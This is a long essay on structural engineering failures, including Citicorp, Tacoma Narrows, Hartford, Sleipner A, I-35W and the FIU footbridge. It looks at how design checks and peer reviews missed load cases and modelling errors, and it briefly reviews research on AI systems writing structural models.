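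### The 2019 reanalysis

Four engineers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had investigated the Hyatt collapse under its earlier name, reexamined the wind loads. *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section and Mid-Side Base* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019) compared face and corner winds on a tower much like Citicorp's.

The engineers didn't have the original wind-tunnel data, so they used measurements from Tokyo Polytechnic University on a model of a square tower five times as tall as it was wide. The model had 500 pressure sensors, each taking 1,000 readings a second for 30 seconds. From these readings, they calculated the force on every floor at each instant, including the effect of the building's vibration. They then compared the demand on 12 parts of the structure with the capacity of each, for a wind of 100 miles an hour (44.6 metres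 per second) at roof level.

| | Face wind | Corner wind |
|---|---|---|
| Peak overturning moment along the wind | 5.35 | 4.31 |
| Peak overturning moment across the wind | 6.01 | 2.90 |
| Peak combined moment | 6.58 | 4.35 |
| Demand as a share of capacity, braces | 72–82% | 53–61% |
| Demand as a share of capacity, legs | 72–89% | 51–61% |

The overturning moment, given here in billions of newton-metres, is the wind's tipping effect on the building. Corner winds were less severe by every measure in the table.

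The row for moments across the wind shows why. Air flowing past a square tower forms swirls on one side and then the other, which rock the tower at right angles to the wind. In a face wind, this rocking tipped the model more strongly than the wind's direct push did.

A rough calculation with the same numbers shows how an engineer working by hand could reach the opposite answer. Suppose a brace responds equally to tipping in either direction, as LeMessurier's figures imply. Counting only the direct push, a face wind gives 5.35 and a corner wind gives 4.31 × 1.41, or about 6.1, which is 14% worse. If we include the rocking, the face wind at its worst combines 6.0 in one direction with about 2.7 in the other, for a total of 8.7, while the corner wind can't exceed about 6.2. This makes face winds much worse, which matches the detailed results for the braces.

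Park and colleagues state several limits of their study. The Tokyo model stood alone in open country, while Citicorp's tower stands among other tall buildings, and they write that they cannot tell how this difference affects the conclusion. They left out the wedge-shaped top, though they do not expect it to matter. They lacked a complete set of blueprints, so they chose the sizes of the steel members themselves. They also did not examine the bolted joints, which LeMessurier feared would fail.

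### The wind-tunnel tests of the 1970s

Dat Duthinh, one of the four, later obtained results from the 1975 tests. The model in those tests included the tower's sloping roof and the buildings within 2,000 feet (610 metres). Duthinh reports that LeMessurier himself said in a 1995 lecture that face winds had caused larger overturning moments than corner winds. This partly addresses the concerns about neighbouring buildings and the tower's shape.

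Duthinh infers from a sketch in the same lecture that LeMessurier modeled a corner wind as full wind loads on two adjacent faces, both peaking at the same moment. That would double the force in some braces. Real gusts on two sides of a building rarely peak together, and the computers of the time could not calculate the force in each brace moment by moment. Duthinh notes that the current American standard lets designers apply only 75% of each load when the two act together.

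However, that rule doesn't fully support Duthinh's argument. In a brace that both loads pull on, the two 75% loads add up to 150%, so a designer who applied the rule to this tower would still need corner braces 50% stronger than a face wind alone requires.

The old tests alone don't show that the braces were strong enough either. They show similar tipping about each axis in face and corner winds, so the force in a brace depends on whether the tipping about both axes peaks at the same time. Only the 2019 study calculated this, using a model of a different building. Duthinh is also surprised that LeMessurier went ahead after consulting Davenport, who had developed methods for handling random gusts. Davenport's group gave LeMessurier forces for each member in 1978, but neither reanalysis includes them.

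### Whether the flaw was real

In NIST's *Blown Away*, Duthinh concludes that a tower safely designed for face winds would also have been safe in quartering winds, whether its joints were bolted or welded. The repairs would then have been unnecessary if the bolted joints were strong enough for face winds, but there are reasons to doubt that they were. By LeMessurier's account, his team had left out the standard margin for the joints and misjudged how far the building's weight would offset the wind. Those errors would have weakened the joints in wind from any direction. The New York code also gave designers a simple table of pressures, which did not cover the sideways rocking that Park and colleagues found so important.

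Accounts from 2025 mostly repeat the original story. ASCE's *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp tower* (2025), a review of Greenburg's book *The Great Miscalculation*, gives the yearly chance of collapse as 1 in 50, or 1 in 16 without the damper. Neither this review nor Holland nor ENR mentions the NIST study, which ASCE had published in its own journal.

I think the load case was missing. LeMessurier had no obvious reason to invent an omission by his own firm, and Hartley never received the calculations she asked for. But LeMessurier was probably wrong that quartering winds were especially dangerous. It is still unclear whether the bolts were too weak for wind from any direction. An engineer could help answer this by checking the joints as built against modern face-wind loads, perhaps starting from the SERENE file.

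The decision to repair still looks sound. Even someone who gave LeMessurier's estimate only a one in ten chance of being right would still have put the yearly risk of the tower falling on midtown Manhattan at about 1 in 160. The repairs cost between $4 million and $8 million.

This uncertainty makes it hard to count Citicorp as a design failure. NBS measured the strength of the connection after the Hyatt walkways fell, but nothing fell at Citicorp, and the welders covered the joints before anyone could test them. The case is famous largely because LeMessurier told the story well, so its fame is weak evidence of how common or serious such errors are. Anyone using a list of cases to estimate what reviews miss should calculate the estimate with and without Citicorp, since including it could change the result for a list of five cases, though it would hardly matter in a list of thirty.

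The Citicorp warning may have been a false alarm. Robertson told the lawyers that they had a very serious problem "if this is in fact the case". He then demanded a thorough review of the rest of the tower, but Morgenstern doesn't describe anyone repeating the calculation behind the 16-year storm.

### Tacoma Narrows and the limits of a theory

The evidence for Tacoma Narrows is much stronger, since a professor filmed the collapse. The bridge opened in July 1940 with a main span of 2,800 feet (853 metres), the third longest in the world. It fell on 7 November in a wind of about 42 miles an hour (68 km/h).

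The state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, first designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge with stiffening trusses 25 feet deep, at an estimated cost of $11 million. Federal officials would not pay that much. The state then hired Leon Moisseiff, one of the country's leading experts on suspension bridges, who replaced the trusses with solid steel girders only 8 feet deep and promised a bridge for $7 million.

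Moisseiff relied on deflection theory, which treats the cables and deck as working together. A heavy deck pulls the cables tight, and tight cables are hard to push out of shape, so a long, heavy bridge needs less stiffening than engineers had once thought. According to *1940 Narrows Bridge*, a history by the Washington State Department of Transportation, the theory treated wind as a force that pushes a bridge sideways. Engineers calculated how far the deck would move and checked that this was acceptable.

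The wind moved the deck up and down instead. Workers noticed the motion during construction, and drivers enjoyed the ride and named the bridge Galloping Gertie. On the morning of the collapse, a clamp on the north cable slipped at mid-span, and the deck began to twist, tilting by as much as 45 degrees each way. The twisting changed the flow of air around the deck, and the air pushed the deck further. When the deck sprang back, the air pushed again in time with the movement. Each twist added more energy from the wind than the structure could dissipate, so the motion grew until the deck broke up. Engineers call this torsional flutter. They still disagree about some details, according to WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*.

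The Tacoma Narrows Bridge failed because it was too flexible, not too weak, so a stronger bridge of the same shape might have twisted in much the same way. *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), the report of the federal board of inquiry, found that the bridge could "resist safely all static forces, including wind". A reviewer who had redone every calculation customary at the time would have passed the design.

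### Condron's objection

In August 1938 the state asked three engineers to review Moisseiff's design. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022) reprints parts of their report. They admitted that "time has not permitted the checking of stresses" and wrote that they had full confidence in Moisseiff. They knew that the bridge was unusually narrow for its length, but they argued that deflection theory had proved that width was limited only by how much sideways movement drivers would tolerate. They thought the span could have been even longer.

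Theodore Condron also reviewed the plans. The News Tribune (1940), a Tacoma newspaper, names him as consulting engineer to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the federal agency that lent money for the bridge. Condron wrote that he did not pretend to be qualified to check the design of a long suspension bridge. He could still see that its proportions were out of line with other bridges:

| Bridge | Main span (feet) | Width (feet) | Span divided by width |
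|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | 3,500 | 106 | 33 |
| Golden Gate | 4,200 | 90 | 47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone | 2,300 | 74 | 31 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 2,800 | 39 | 72 |

Condron judged the design sound except for its "unusual narrowness" and asked the state to seriously consider a wider bridge before it signed a contract. He softened this advice by adding that the bridge was probably sound anyway. The state had a confident report from three engineers, Moisseiff was famous, and a wider bridge would have strained the budget. The state adopted his design without widening it. Griggs thinks the panel and Condron both gave Moisseiff the benefit of the doubt because of his standing, although this was his first suspension bridge as chief designer.

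Condron did not predict the collapse, and the narrow width was only part of the problem. Eldridge's design had the same width and nearly the same ratio of width to span, 1 to 67, but engineers who have studied it believe it would still be standing because its trusses were deeper. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge was much wider for its length, but it also had shallow girders and moved in the wind. Condron was right that nobody had built a long bridge with such proportions. That point might have led to a closer look at the girders, because their depth was 1/350 of the span, compared with 1/209 at Bronx-Whitestone.

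When the bridge was finished, David Glenn, a federal field engineer on the site, reported faults in the design and refused to recommend that his agency accept the bridge. The agency accepted it anyway. It dismissed Glenn in January 1941, two weeks after newspapers revealed his warning, according to WSDOT's *Aftermath*.

The board of inquiry was kinder to those who had trusted Moisseiff, holding that the federal agencies were "entirely justified" in relying on the reputation of the state's consultants. Griggs (2022) notes that Othmar Ammann, one of the board's three members, had worked extensively with Moisseiff. Ammann had also designed the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, so he wasn't a neutral judge of what the profession should have known. The collapse is good evidence against relying on reputation instead of checking the design.

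### A missing load and an unknown failure mode

The omission at Citicorp and the failure at Tacoma call for different kinds of checking. At Citicorp, a reviewer could have added wind at 45 degrees to the list of loads and calculated its effect with everyday methods. Hartley did this as an undergraduate. The answer might have been too high, but it would have led the engineers to look at the joints before anyone built them.

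The loads checked for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge included wind, and the design passed. But the checks left out a failure mode that nobody was considering, so rechecking the calculations would only have made everyone more confident in the design.

Engineers could have known about the danger. Windstorms had wrecked or badly damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889. The board acknowledged that aerodynamic forces had destroyed lighter and shorter bridges, but wrote that engineers had not realised such forces would affect one this large. J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, wrote a few months after the collapse that these troubles "had simply been forgotten". In *Errors Bridge Centuries*, an exchange of letters with Levitsky, the engineering writer Henry Petroski agreed that the danger had long been evident.

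Engineers of the 1930s had no accepted way to calculate flutter, but testing a model before construction could have revealed at least part of the hazard. By the autumn of 1940, F. B. Farquharson of the University of Washington had tested a model 54 feet (16 metres) long. He concluded correctly that the flat sides of the girders were adding to the motion, and suggested covering them with rounded panels. The state had already ordered the steel for the panels when the bridge fell.

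To catch a missing load, a reviewer can list the load cases before looking at the designer's list. The reviewer's list should include wind from several directions and loads that act together. When a structure is unusual, such as one whose columns are not at the corners, the reviewer should recheck design habits that are safe for ordinary buildings. If the force on a part is the small difference between two large forces, the reviewer should also vary each large force slightly to see how the result changes.

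No such list can include a failure mode that nobody has thought of. But the reviewer can still compare the design's proportions with those of structures that have stood for years, as Condron did. If the design falls far outside their range, the designer should have to produce evidence from tests, because a calculation may rest on assumptions that hold only for the older structures.

Every designer of long bridges now knows about flutter. WSDOT reports that the United States government requires wind-tunnel tests for all bridges built with federal money. An ordinary review today should catch a design that leaves out this load case.

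## Checking the calculations: Hartford, Sleipner A and the I-35W bridge

After listing the right loads, a designer still has to work out how they spread through the structure, usually with a simplified model. The designers of the Hartford arena roof, the Sleipner A offshore platform and the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis each left something important out of their calculations. Most of the people who checked these structures relied on the same calculations or assumptions. A few lines of arithmetic, or taking a measurement seriously, would have exposed each error.

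### The Hartford roof and its missing braces

Early on 18 January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut fell 83 feet (25 metres) to the arena floor during a snowstorm. About 5,000 basketball fans had left a few hours earlier, and nobody was hurt. The city's panel hired the engineering firm Lev Zetlin Associates (LZA) to find the cause. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) describes the firm's findings.

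The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars. It measured 300 by 360 feet (91 by 110 metres) and stood on four legs. It had a top and a bottom layer of horizontal bars, joined by diagonal bars. As in any sagging beam, the load mostly squeezed the top layer and stretched the bottom one.

A long, thin bar under compression fails by buckling, which means that it bows sideways, as a plastic ruler does when you press on its ends. Holding the bar at its midpoint helps a great deal, because the force needed to buckle a slender bar falls with the square of the length between supports. The top bars at Hartford were 30 feet (9.14 metres) long, and the designers counted on braces at the midpoints, 15 feet from each end. Without those braces, a slender bar keeps only a quarter of its strength:

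(15 ÷ 30)² = ¼

The roof had extra diagonals running to the midpoints of the top bars. Along the edges, as Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* explains, these diagonals lay in the same sloping plane as the top bars, so they could stop a bar from bowing within that plane but not out of it. The inner bars had some bracing, but it was attached through a flexible connection and held them less firmly than the designers had assumed.

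None of this could show up in the computer model. LZA found that the model contained only the main bars and applied the roof's weight only at the main joints. It left out the extra diagonals, so the analysis did not test the assumed 15-foot length.

LZA calculated that the top bars along the east and west edges were overloaded by 852%, so they had to carry about nine and a half times what they should have. The missing bracing explains at most a factor of four of this overload. Some edge bars also had posts pressing on their midpoints, which bent them, and nobody had designed them for bending. The frame was also heavier than the designers had estimated. The roof fell under a total load of 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, about half the 140 it should have been able to hold.

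Loomis, Loomis and Loomis disagreed, concluding that the bars had most probably failed by twisting rather than bowing. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld at the scoreboard, and the roof's own engineers disputed LZA's findings. The parties settled out of court, so no judge ruled on the cause. Whether the bars bowed or twisted matters little for a reviewer, because the designers had apparently assumed that both effects would be negligible. Each bar consisted of four steel angles arranged in a cross, a shape that bends and twists under fairly low stress, according to Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center*.

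### Twice the predicted sag

Workers assembled the frame on the ground, where the inspection agency reported too much sag at some of the joints. After jacks lifted the frame into place, but before the roof deck went on, the measured sag was about twice what the computer had predicted. The engineers replied that differences between theory and reality were to be expected.

Some difference is, but a simple division shows that this one was too large. Sag grows in proportion to load, and the frame weighed 23 pounds per square foot instead of the estimated 18:

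23 ÷ 18 = 1.28

The extra weight alone would have made the frame sag about 28% more than predicted. It sagged about 100% more, so the frame must also have been much more flexible than modeled. The engineers should therefore have rechecked the model's assumptions about how the bars supported each other.

They had other chances to catch the problem. The subcontractor installing the outside panels found that the frame had sagged too much for them to fit. The project manager told him to deal with it or take responsibility for the delay, so he cut and remade the panel supports. A photograph taken during construction shows two top bars bowed. In 1974 a member of the public asked about the sag, and the engineers and the contractor again assured the city that the roof was safe.

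The architect had recommended hiring a structural engineer to oversee construction, but the construction manager refused, calling it a waste of money. Hartford also did not require the peer review it usually demanded for projects of this size. LZA thought such a review would probably have found the errors, but that depends on how the reviewer checked the design. Rerunning the computer model with 15-foot bars would have reproduced the designers' answer, while a reviewer who started from the drawings and asked what held each midpoint in place would have had a good chance of finding the problem.

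### Sleipner A and its coarse mesh

Sleipner A was to be a gas platform in the North Sea for Statoil, the Norwegian state oil company. Its concrete base had 24 hollow cells, each 12 metres across, with four shafts rising from them. In August 1991 the crew was lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord to prepare for attaching the deck when a cell wall gave way and the base sank. Nobody was injured. The research institute SINTEF puts the loss at about $700 million.

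The failure began at a tricell, the roughly triangular space where three round cells meet. Seawater filled this space and pressed harder on the surrounding concrete walls as the base went down. Each wall acted like a short beam held at both ends. The water pressure acted to slide the middle of the wall outward past its ends, and shear is the force within the wall that resists this sliding.

Norwegian Contractors, which designed and built the base for Statoil, calculated the forces by finite element analysis. A program divides the structure into a mesh of small blocks, called elements, and works out how each deforms together with its neighbours. It assumes that stress varies in some simple way within each element, so large elements can smooth out a steep change. For example, the shear in a tricell wall rises from zero in the middle to its highest value at each end. If a single element covered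 half the wall and gave only the average shear, the result would be half the true maximum. Smaller elements near the end would give a closer result.

The model of Sleipner A had 23,000 elements, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss*. These had to cover the entire base, and the mesh was too crude at the tricells. SINTEF reports that the analysis understated the shear there by 47%, while NAFEMS (2016), an association for engineering simulation, puts it at about 45%. By SINTEF's figure, the real shear was about 1.9 times the calculated one, far more than an ordinary safety margin covers.

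### Estimating the shear by hand

An engineer could have calculated the shear at the ends of the wall from the water load alone, without a mesh, because the two ends together must carry the whole load. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06 (April 2016)*, which sets the tricell wall as an exercise, recommends estimating such forces by hand wherever possible. Calculating the bending does require a model, because it depends on how stiff the wall is compared with the concrete around it.

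Suppose a wall 4 metres long has 60 metres of water pressing on it. The pressure is about 600 kN on each square metre, so a strip of wall one metre high has to resist

600 × 4 = 2,400 kN

and each end takes half of that, 1,200 kN. If the computer output showed 640 kN, the engineer would know that almost half of the water's push had gone missing. The estimate doesn't need to be precise to reveal an error this large.

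The program may also have calculated a more accurate result. NAFEMS points out that the stresses inside the elements need not balance the applied load, especially in a coarse mesh, but the forces at the nodes, where elements join, do. Adding up those forces at the end of the wall would have been another way to catch the discrepancy.

The designers then based the reinforcement on the wrong figure. Stirrups are steel bars that run through the thickness of a wall and hold it together against shear. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* reports that the failed wall had none because the computer analysis had so badly underestimated the shear. Anyone who checked the steel against the calculated forces would therefore have found nothing wrong.

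The detailing was poor as well. The steel bars with T-shaped heads that crossed the joint were too short. With bars about half a metre longer, or with stirrups continued further up the wall, the tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water, which would have been enough because the base had only about 5 metres left to descend. Statoil also found that nobody had designed the tricell joint separately. It had the same shear reinforcement as the ordinary walls between the cells, although the forces there were different.

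*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) recommends tying the preliminary design more closely to the computer analysis. Lawrence also wants this comparison between a simple early model and a detailed later one. The danger was known before 1991. According to NAFEMS, John Robinson, one of its founders, observed in the early 1970s that modelling errors were commonplace and that a computer-aided catastrophe was only a matter of time.

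### The I-35W bridge and its thin plates

On the evening of 1 August 2007, the main span of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis fell into the Mississippi with rush-hour traffic on it, killing 13 people and injuring 145. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the collapse to steel plates half an inch (12.7 mm) thick. Most of this account comes from the NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008).

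Two steel trusses, frames of straight bars arranged in triangles, held up the I-35W bridge's roadway. Flat gusset plates on either side of the bars tied them together at the joints. In a January 2008 letter, the NTSB reported undersized plates at 8 of the main trusses' 112 joints. Its final report raised the number to 12 joints, whose 24 plates should all have been about an inch thick.

The collapse began at a joint called U10. NTSB lists the design forces in the bars that meet there, and they allow a rough check of the plates. The top bar on one side pulls on the joint with 9,550 kN, and the top bar on the other side pushes on it with 4,110 kN. Both forces act in the same direction, as when one person pulls a cart and another pushes it from behind. The diagonal bars below have to resist the total, which can reach them only through the plates:

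9,550 + 4,110 = 13,660 kN

If the two plates were 99 inches (2,515 mm) long, as they were at L11, another of the undersized joints, their combined cross-section was about 63,900 square millimetres and the stress was 214 newtons per square millimetre. The code allowed 186 for this steel in tension, and less in shear. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because the design forces in different bars may not peak at the same time, but it was enough to justify a full calculation. Federal engineers did that calculation after the collapse and found that the shear was more than twice what the code allowed.

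A former employee of the design firm, Sverdrup & Parcel, had kept some preliminary calculations. They covered only the force passing from one top bar to the next and left out the diagonals. At U10, where one top bar pulls and the other pushes, little force passes from one to the other, which would explain why a thin plate looked thick enough.

The drawings also showed a code violation that anyone could have found with a ruler. The code required a stiffener on any free edge longer than 48 times the plate's thickness, or 24 inches for these plates. The free edge at U10 measured 30 inches and had no stiffener. The NTSB found that adding one would not have made the plates strong enough, but a reviewer who noticed the violation would have had a reason to ask how the designers had sized them.

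### How the bridge stood for 40 years

The code limited the stress in the steel to 55% of the level at which it starts to stretch permanently, so a plate half as thick as required had almost no margin left for unusual loads. The NTSB's computer models showed that small areas of the U10 plates were already stretching permanently under the bridge's own weight when it opened in 1967.

The loads then grew. The table shows the force in the diagonal that finally pushed through the joint, as a share of the force the designers had planned for.

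| Stage | Share of design force |
|---|---|
| Original weight, without traffic | 77% |
| After a thicker deck, 1977 | 90% |
| After heavier barriers, 1998 | 95% |
| At the collapse, with traffic and construction materials | 105% |

On the day of the collapse, a repaving crew had put sand, gravel and vehicles close to the weak joint. This load added about 3% to the bridge's weight but accounted for about 11% of the force in the diagonal. The NTSB concluded that plates designed to the code would have carried the full load safely.

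### Why every check left the plates out

Under Sverdrup & Parcel's careful checking procedure, a checker marked corrections in blue pencil, the designer marked disagreements in green, and the checker then made sure they had settled every point. But the procedure didn't require anyone to list the calculations that should exist. The firm's calculations for the plates in the smaller floor trusses survive and are correct. Neither its successor company nor the state could find final calculations for the plates in the main trusses. The NTSB concluded that the firm knew how to do these calculations but had not done all of them.

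The engineer who detailed the joints was still in training. He told investigators he had assumed a more senior person would size the plates for the diagonals. The colleague he had in mind said that, judging by his own timesheets, he would have done only preliminary work on the bridge. As with the walkway connection at the Hyatt, two people could each believe that the other had dealt with the plates.

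In February 1964, federal officials examined a drawing of one joint, U12, near U10, and found it satisfactory apart from a lopsided rivet pattern. The state's procedure for checking consultants' plans did not cover gusset plate calculations. When the NTSB asked 14 states how they reviewed bridge designs, it found that their checks left out gusset plates and connections. Ten of the 14 had approved designs that later turned out to be deficient in other ways.

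The next opportunity came when the bridge grew heavier. The owner is supposed to respond to such a change by calculating a new load rating, which sets how heavy a vehicle the bridge can carry. Workers thickened the deck from 6.5 to 8.5 inches, according to MPR News' *NTSB investigators surprised by what they found* (2008), and Minnesota then calculated a new rating in 1979. It did more calculations in 1995 and 1997. The national guidance for these ratings included methods for the bars of a truss but not for the gusset plates that join them, and the common software could not include the plates. Engineers generally believed that the plates were stronger than the bars, so leaving them out seemed harmless.

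Such a rating would not have predicted the collapse even if it had included the construction materials on the bridge. After the collapse, the state analysed the bridge with those materials in place at NTSB's request, using the usual methods, and found that every part it considered was strong enough.

Inspectors visited the bridge every year from 1971. Photographs from 1999 and 2003 show gusset plates at U10 and the matching joints at the other end of the span bowed by roughly half an inch to an inch. A state inspection engineer had noticed the bowing and decided that it dated from construction. He said he had been taught that gusset plates were overdesigned, with safety factors of 2 to 3. The bowing never appeared in a report because, he said, inspections recorded deterioration, not design problems. The NTSB could not establish what had bent the plates, but it concluded that properly designed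 plates would have been thick enough not to bend.

Meanwhile the state worried about cracks in the bars and set aside $1.5 million to reinforce them. Its consultant, URS, photographed almost every part of the bridge but assumed that the gusset plates met the code, because calculating their real strength was complicated. After the collapse, engineers finally checked the plates on Minnesota's other truss bridges and soon found more problems. In May 2008 the state closed two lanes of the Blatnik Bridge in Duluth because 16 of its plates had too little safety margin.

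### Calculations that can contradict the designer

A reviewer who reruns the designer's model learns whether the designer used it correctly, but not whether the model resembles the structure. In one case from the NTSB's survey, the designer of a concrete box girder bridge assumed that its three upright walls would each carry a third of the load. Repeating the designer's arithmetic would not have exposed the error. The middle wall actually carried 40% of the load, and inspectors found cracks when the bridge was about 40% complete.

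Computers have made it harder to question such assumptions. The NTSB heard that in the 1960s state engineers could follow a calculation step by step. By 2008 they received printouts of results. To check these properly, they would have had to confirm everything the designer had typed in, which the states did not normally do.

A reviewer does better to start from the drawings and estimate the forces in a few important parts by hand before looking at the designer's results. The shear at Sleipner A and the plate thickness at I-35W were each wrong by a factor of about two, and the edge bars at Hartford by much more, so an estimate accurate to within 20% or so would have revealed all three errors. It would not reveal an error of 10%, but the safety margin usually covers that.

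The parts chosen should include joints. Designers often model a joint as a single point, so the results give the forces arriving at that point but don't show whether the real plates, bolts or concrete can pass them on. The federal contractor who re-analysed the I-35W bridge used such a model, with no gusset plates, and confirmed that the forces originally calculated for the main trusses were accurate.

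Measurements on site are a further check that doesn't depend on anyone's model. But they are easy to explain away when the people who receive them also made the prediction. Before construction, the engineer and the owner could agree to stop work if the measured sag differs from the predicted sag by more than a set limit. At Hartford, even a generous limit, say 30%, would have stopped the job before the deck went on. An outside engineer could then have investigated the cause, which is safer than leaving it to the designers.

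### AI systems that write structural models

Researchers have begun testing whether large language models, AI systems that produce text and code, can build structural models from a written description. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which such systems wrote scripts for three analysis programs and attempted each problem ten times on each program. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed every problem on two of the three programs. Some of its scripts deviated slightly from the required format, and the program did not load them. Such a failure is a nuisance but not very dangerous, because the engineer gets no answer to rely on.

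A model that runs but describes the wrong structure is more worrying. *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025) reports on frames that Meta's Llama 3.3 produced. The researchers corrected the code by hand so that they could draw the frames, and found that some had parts that did not connect. On a screen, a beam that stops just short of a column can look joined to it, but in the calculation no load passes between them.

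*A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) tested Llama 3.3 on eight beam problems. The model's answers showed a general understanding of the mechanics but were not reliably correct when the researchers repeated a problem. It did much better when it wrote code for a program to run instead of working out the answer itself.

Newer AI systems have since overtaken the ones tested, so the failure rates are a poor guide to what an engineer would get today. The tests also supplied a complete description of each structure. At Hartford, the description itself was wrong, and a system that turned it into flawless code would have reproduced the 15-foot bars. An engineer reviewing an AI-written structural model therefore needs to compare it with the drawings, joint by joint, and estimate a few of the forces by hand, even if the code runs without errors.

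## Choosing an independent checker: the Florida International University bridge and falsified designs

Florida required an outside design review for a footbridge at Florida International University (FIU) in Miami, whereas Hartford had skipped the review it usually demanded. An outside firm certified the bridge's design in February 2017. The main span fell onto the road below on 15 March 2018, five days after crews had set it in place, and killed six people. According to NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the firm had cut its price and schedule to get the job, left the joint that failed out of its review, and lacked the state's qualification for such work.

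An outside reviewer can also fail because the designer is dishonest. In Japan, an architect faked earthquake calculations for years, and the bodies that approved buildings kept accepting them.

### A bridge with a single row of bars

FIU wanted a footbridge across an eight-lane road that carried about 60,000 vehicles a day. It hired the contractor MCM to design and build the bridge, and MCM hired FIGG Bridge Engineers to do the design. Bolton Perez inspected the work for the university. The Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) supervised the project because it used federal money.

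FIGG designed a concrete truss. Most truss bridges have a row of bars along each side, but this one had a single row down the middle, joining the walkway deck to a canopy above it. If one bar or joint failed, nothing else could carry its load. Crews built the main span, 174 feet (53 metres) long, beside the road and moved it onto its piers on 10 March. A second span and a tower were still to be built, so the main span stood on its own.

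### The joint between members 11 and 12

At the north end of the span, a sloping bar called member 11 and an upright called member 12 met the deck. Member 11 came down at about 32 degrees and carried a large compressive force, which pressed the joint down onto the deck and pushed it along the deck towards the open end of the bridge, as the foot of a leaning ladder tends to slide away from the wall.

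Workers had cast the deck first and the truss on top of it once the deck had hardened, so the joint could slide along the surface between the two layers of concrete. Steel bars crossing that surface held it in place, and so did friction, which depends on the clamping force pressing the layers together. The bridge code adds the strength of the steel to the clamping force, multiplies by a friction factor (1.0 in this design) and takes off 10%. With FIGG's numbers, the capacity was:

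0.9 × (1,280 + 5,490) = 6,090 kN

FIGG calculated that member 11 would push along the deck with a force of 4,350 kN, so the joint seemed stronger than it needed to be. After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) each modelled the bridge with different software, and their results agreed closely.

| | FIGG's design | FHWA's check |
|---|---|---|
| Push along the deck (demand) | 4,350 kN | 8,030–8,210 kN |
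| Clamping force | 5,490 kN | 4,300 kN |
| Capacity of the joint | 6,090 kN | 5,020 kN |
| Demand as a share of capacity | 71% | 160–163% |

FIGG overestimated the joint's capacity because it multiplied the bridge's weight by the code's factor of 1.25 and added the weight of a crowd. Raising a load is cautious when the load only pushes a structure toward failure, but here the weight also clamped the joint together, so raising it made the joint look stronger. FHWA used the bridge's real weight and recommends that designers reduce it by 10% in this calculation.

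The error in the demand was larger, and the NTSB could not establish where it came from. FIGG had run four computer models of the bridge. One gave a push of 8,850 kN at this joint, but FIGG designed the joint using results from other models.

The two forces in FIGG's calculation also contradict each other. The same sloping bar causes both the clamping and the push, and at this angle it pushes along the deck about 1.6 times as hard as it presses down. A clamping force of 5,490 kN therefore goes with a push of about

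5,490 × 1.61 = 8,840 kN

This is twice the push that FIGG designed for. It matches the push in the model that FIGG set aside, because FIGG had taken the clamping force from that model and the push from another. A reviewer could have found the mismatch with a calculator and the angle on the drawing.

The main span first had to stand over traffic without the tower and the second span. Those would have helped to hold the joint in the finished bridge, so a lower figure might have been defensible for that stage.

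By FHWA's figures, the joint needed nearly four times as much steel as FIGG provided. Two of the eight main steel bars did little to resist sliding because the crack passed above them, and pipes running through the concrete weakened the joint further. The matching joint at the south end had an even worse calculated shortfall, with a demand more than twice its capacity, but it held because the concrete around it happened to be thicker.

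### Nineteen days of cracks

On 24 February, workers removed the temporary supports and the span began to carry its own weight. As they did so, they heard a loud crack and found damage at the joint. The cracks grew quickly after 10 March, when crews released the steel rods they had tightened inside member 11 for the move. By 13 March some cracks were 3 to 4 inches (8 to 10 cm) deep. The NTSB found they were more than 40 times as wide as the 0.4 mm that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete.

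That day, FIGG's design manager wrote to MCM that "this is not a safety issue". On the morning of the collapse, the engineer of record saw the cracks himself and said they looked "more significant in person than on the photographs". He then told a meeting of all the main parties, including FDOT, that there was no safety concern.

FIGG decided to tighten the rods in member 11 again, probably to clamp the joint together. But the rods ran along the member, which sloped, so every 100 kN of clamping they added came with 160 kN of push along the joint. With a friction factor of 1.0, the extra clamping could resist only 100 kN of that push. The span fell just after workers finished tightening the rods, while cars waited at a red light underneath.

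Nobody outside FIGG had checked this plan. The engineer of record considered the plan a return to the bridge's "pre-existing condition" and therefore not a design change, which would have required a new peer review. NTSB disagreed, because the joint had cracked and shifted since the rods were last tight. Bolton, Perez later reported that someone at the meeting had asked for a peer review of the repairs before they began. The subcontractor that was to tighten the rods had also written that the engineer of record needed to analyse the bridge first. MCM replied that the subcontractor had misunderstood.

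The road stayed open, although FIGG and MCM had both arranged closures before. Closing it did not require knowing why the joint was cracking, and would have saved the five people who died in their cars.

### How the review lost a third of its time

FDOT required an independent peer review because the bridge was a new type. FDOT's manual said the review was "not simply a check" of the designer's plans and calculations. The reviewer had to verify the design using different software and methods.

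FIGG had planned to give the job to another of its own offices and had not included an outside reviewer in its price. At a meeting in June 2016, FDOT told FIGG it had to use a separate firm. FIGG then collected three bids, of $110,000, $85,000 and $63,000. The highest came from Louis Berger, which described its offer as "very thorough" and warned that a lower fee might mean less effort, but offered to revise its price. The next day, FIGG and Louis Berger agreed on $61,000 for the same scope of work. Louis Berger also cut its schedule from ten weeks to seven to meet FIGG's requirements.

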